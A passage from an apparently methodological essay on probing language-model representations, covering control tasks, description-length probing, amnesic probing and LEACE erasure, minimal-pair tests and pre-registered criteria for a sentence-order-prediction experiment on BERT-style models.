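| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good by accuracy, but the large one could have learned most of its answers by memorising words. Comparing vectors by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which ones look better. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer scored higher than its second on accuracy (97.2 against 96.6) but lower on selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

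A word-by-word control doesn't carry over directly to sentences, because few sentences occur twice. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that could be adapted. Its probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will work when researchers patch them into another run. Early states work more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. For discourse relations, researchers could shuffle labels among pairs that open with the same kinds of word. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only how the opening words predict the relation.

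*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that queries the model through a prompt. The probe scored 74.5% on a control task with random part-of-speech labels, and by Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective in the study, though another test had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that vectors can't contain the answers to a random task. That objection seems right, because the control labels depend on word identity, which the vectors encode. Low selectivity may therefore mean that word identity is easy to read from the vectors, not that the probe is too powerful.

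### Description length

Voita and Titov's alternative counts the bits needed to send the labels to somebody who already has the vectors. In the simpler version of their method, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without compression. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. With $K$ possible labels, the total is

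$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $t_i$ is the number of labels sent after block $i$, $S$ is the number of blocks and $\theta_i$ are the weights of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels.

Suppose 10,000 pairs of sentences each have one of two possible labels. Without a probe, encoding the labels takes 10,000 bits. Once a probe gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, each further label takes only 0.15 bits. The total is about 1,900 bits if the probe gets that good after 500 pairs, and about 5,800 if it takes 5,000 pairs. Final accuracy would be identical in the two cases, but the property is much easier to find in the first set of vectors.

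A probe on ELMo's context-free word vectors predicted random part-of-speech labels more accurately (96.3%) than real ones (93.7%). Code length correctly favoured the real labels, which took 173,000 bits to encode, compared with 302,000 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy favoured the random labels in eight and code length in none. *Pareto Probing* (2020) makes a related case for judging accuracy and probe complexity together, since researchers can game either one alone.

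Code length, like accuracy, depends on the read-out. The team should calculate code length for the [CLS] vector, the token average and a learned weighting of tokens, at several layers, and with sentence pairs encoded both together and separately. An advantage for SOP in the token average would be more interesting than one in the final [CLS] vector, which would mean little because MLM alone leaves that vector untrained.

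### A probe that finds unused information

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built a small example in which a probe found information known to be useless for the task. They trained a recurrent network on pairs of strings made of the letters *a* and *b*, where the first string "entails" the second if both begin with the same letter. For example, *b* entails *ba* but not *ab*. They then inserted a *c* at a random position after the first letter in half of the strings. The *c* was unrelated to the right answer, but a probe on the network's vectors could detect it well above chance.

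Suppose the vector for a string has two entries, one for its first letter and one for whether it contains a *c*. A probe can read the second entry perfectly even if the network's own classifier gives it a weight of zero. Networks with fewer hidden units encoded less about the *c* but solved the task just as well, so spare capacity seems to be part of the reason networks encode information they don't use.

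The same researchers found that much of what a probe detects may predate the training under study. When they probed entailment models for the tense of the main verb, accuracy with averaged vectors was 82.5% for models that started from pre-trained word vectors and 61.4% for models that started from random ones. For the SOP experiment, this is another reason to compare versions with each other instead of attributing a high probe score to SOP.

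### Removing a property from the vectors

If a model uses a property, deleting it from the vectors should change the model's behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property, projected the probe's directions out of the vectors, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label, then fed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In a separate control, they gave the correct labels back to see whether performance recovered.

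When the words were visible in the input, BERT predicted them with 94% accuracy. Removing information about coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered this to 62%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 90%. BERT evidently relied on parts of speech, or on something closely tied to them. A probe could also tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. With the words masked, as in pre-training, removing it lowered accuracy by less than a point. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal lowered word-prediction accuracy.

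Later work has found that this method can go wrong in several ways, most obviously by removing too much information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and needed 779 projections to remove grammatical relations from vectors with only 768 entries. Accuracy fell to 8.7%, but the same number of random projections lowered it to 4.7%, so the fall was not evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. With mean projection, which removes only the directions along which the class averages differ, 41 projections lowered accuracy to 79.5%, while random ones left it at 94.0%. BERT's predictions therefore do depend on grammatical relations, but far less than the original method suggested.

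It is just as easy to remove too little, as many researchers do when they delete only the single direction that a probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example of why this fails. Suppose a vector stores a property twice, as $h=(y,y)$, and the probe reads the first entry. Deleting that entry leaves $(0,y)$. The old probe stops working, but a new one can read $y$ from the second entry. In Jiang's tests on small sequence models, retrained probes recovered their accuracy every time. One pre-trained model lost 0.02% of its accuracy on a counting task when Jiang deleted the probe's direction, but almost all of it when Jiang deleted every direction from which a linear probe could recover the answer. A researcher who stopped at the first result would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't need the information.

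Retraining the probe after each deletion catches this error and takes little compute. The choice of layer also matters, because in every pre-trained model Jiang studied, probes worked best several layers above the point where deletion did the most damage.

*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for removing all linear information about a property while changing the vectors as little as possible. When the labels $z$ are known, it subtracts whatever a linear regression on the label can predict:

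$$h'=h-\Sigma_{hz}\Sigma_{zz}^{+}\left(z-\mathbb{E}[z]\right)$$

$\Sigma_{hz}$ is the covariance between vectors and labels, and $\Sigma_{zz}^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of the labels' covariance. For Jiang's example this gives $h'=(\bar y,\bar y)$, where $\bar y$ is the average of $y$, so both copies disappear together.

But the guarantee covers only linear information. Suppose two entries $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1 at random, and the property is whether they differ. Both classes have the same average vector, so LEACE removes nothing, yet a probe with a hidden layer can recover the property perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even when the class averages are equal, a linear score can still rank one class above the other more often than chance. Stronger, nonlinear methods exist, but *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that they may also do more collateral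 damage.

Correlations between properties are also a problem. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) set up conditions that strongly favoured learning only the intended property, and the probe still gave weight to others. In ordinary text, sentences that open with a pronoun usually come later in a passage, so removing "order" would probably remove some information about pronouns. A newer method, SPLINCE, preserves the vectors' covariance with the main task's label, which helps if the correlation is with that label.

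*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) combines the two main risks in one score. Completeness $C$ measures how fully an intervention changes its target, selectivity $S$ measures how well it leaves other properties alone (a different sense from Hewitt and Liang's), and reliability is their harmonic mean:

$$R=\frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

An erasure method that changes nothing has perfect selectivity but no completeness, so its reliability is zero. The SOP team should report completeness and selectivity for each version of the model. If the erasure works better on one version than on another, a difference in their behaviour may be due to the erasure rather than the training.

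### Minimal pairs and paraphrases

Behaviour is easier to test directly, by changing the passage and leaving the vectors alone. In *Mara left her umbrella on the train. It rained all afternoon. She came home ____*, the team can replace the middle sentence and measure how strongly the model prefers *soaked* to *dry*:

$$m(x)=\log p(\textit{soaked}\mid x)-\log p(\textit{dry}\mid x)$$

| Middle sentence | What should happen to $m$ |
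|---|---|
| It rained all afternoon. | (starting point) |
| Showers fell until evening. | Hardly change |
| The rain never came. | Fall sharply |

The last two sentences test whether a model relies on word association or sense. *The rain never came* contains *rain* but means that none fell, while *Showers fell until evening* shares no content word with the original. A model that relies on the word *rain* would get both wrong. The team needs both tests, because a model that ignored the middle sentence would be perfectly consistent across paraphrases.

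The test involves no fine-tuning, so the models can't learn the skill from labelled examples, as the RoBERTa trained on shuffled words did. To avoid the correlated answers that make HANS scores unstable, the team should write a few hundred different situations instead of generating thousands of items from a handful of templates.

Some tests should also use a different format from SOP, which trains models to compare two segments through the [CLS] vector, as most entailment tests do. Questions about negation, quantities or who did what to whom, set within one continuous passage and answered without [CLS], would not give SOP-trained models the advantage of a familiar format.

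### Deciding in advance what counts

With four versions, several read-outs and a dozen tests, some result will favour SOP by chance. Before training starts, the team should therefore publish its main measure for each claim and the results that would and wouldn't support that claim.

| Claim | Would support it | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| The score changed | A higher GLUE average than both the format-only and shuffled-label versions, across seeds | A gain over plain MLM alone, or in the best run |
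| The representation changed | A shorter code for a named property other than order, in the token average as well as [CLS], after the controls | A better [CLS] probe, or vectors that are more spread out |
| The use of meaning changed | Larger responses to changes of sense, with paraphrase consistency at least as good, on tests unlike SOP | Better sentence ordering, or any probe result |

An intervention could strengthen the evidence for the last claim. If erasing the distinction between wet and dry weather from the model's representations removes SOP's advantage on the umbrella passages, and erasing random directions doesn't, the model probably uses that distinction to choose the word.

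Researchers should also specify in the plan what would count as no effect. If the two versions had equal GLUE averages over seven runs each, the 95% interval for the difference would still be about ±0.3 points. That would rule out a gain of 0.5 points but not one of 0.2.

### Whether broad behaviour is enough

Some people would say that the probes and interventions are irrelevant. On this view, a model understands sentences if it responds correctly to changes in meaning and ignores changes in wording, on topics and tasks it never trained on, because that is all "understanding" means. We judge other people this way, without looking at their neurons. Alan Turing argued similarly in 1950, when he proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of conversation. There is also a practical argument that erasure methods can remove too much or too little, while a behavioural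 test at least measures something the model's users care about.

A common objection to behavioural tests is that the same behaviour can have very different causes. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous stored list. It would pass Turing's test, but few people would say that it understood anything. BERT is far too small to store such a list, but it can combine many partial shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT, for instance, performed similarly on MNLI but differently on HANS.

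A defender of the behavioural view can answer that HANS also tests behaviour, so the copies looked alike only because MNLI was too narrow. That seems right, so the example doesn't refute the view. But any real set of tests is finite, and some gap like the one between MNLI and HANS may always remain. Evidence about how a model reaches its answers helps to predict what it will do on untested inputs, so even a committed behaviourist has a reason to collect it.

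For the SOP experiment, the two views are likely to disagree only if behaviour improves broadly but erasing the property makes no difference. In that case, the behavioural evidence should count for more, because the erasure may have missed a nonlinear copy of the information. If the vectors change but behaviour doesn't, neither view supports saying that the model understands sentences better.
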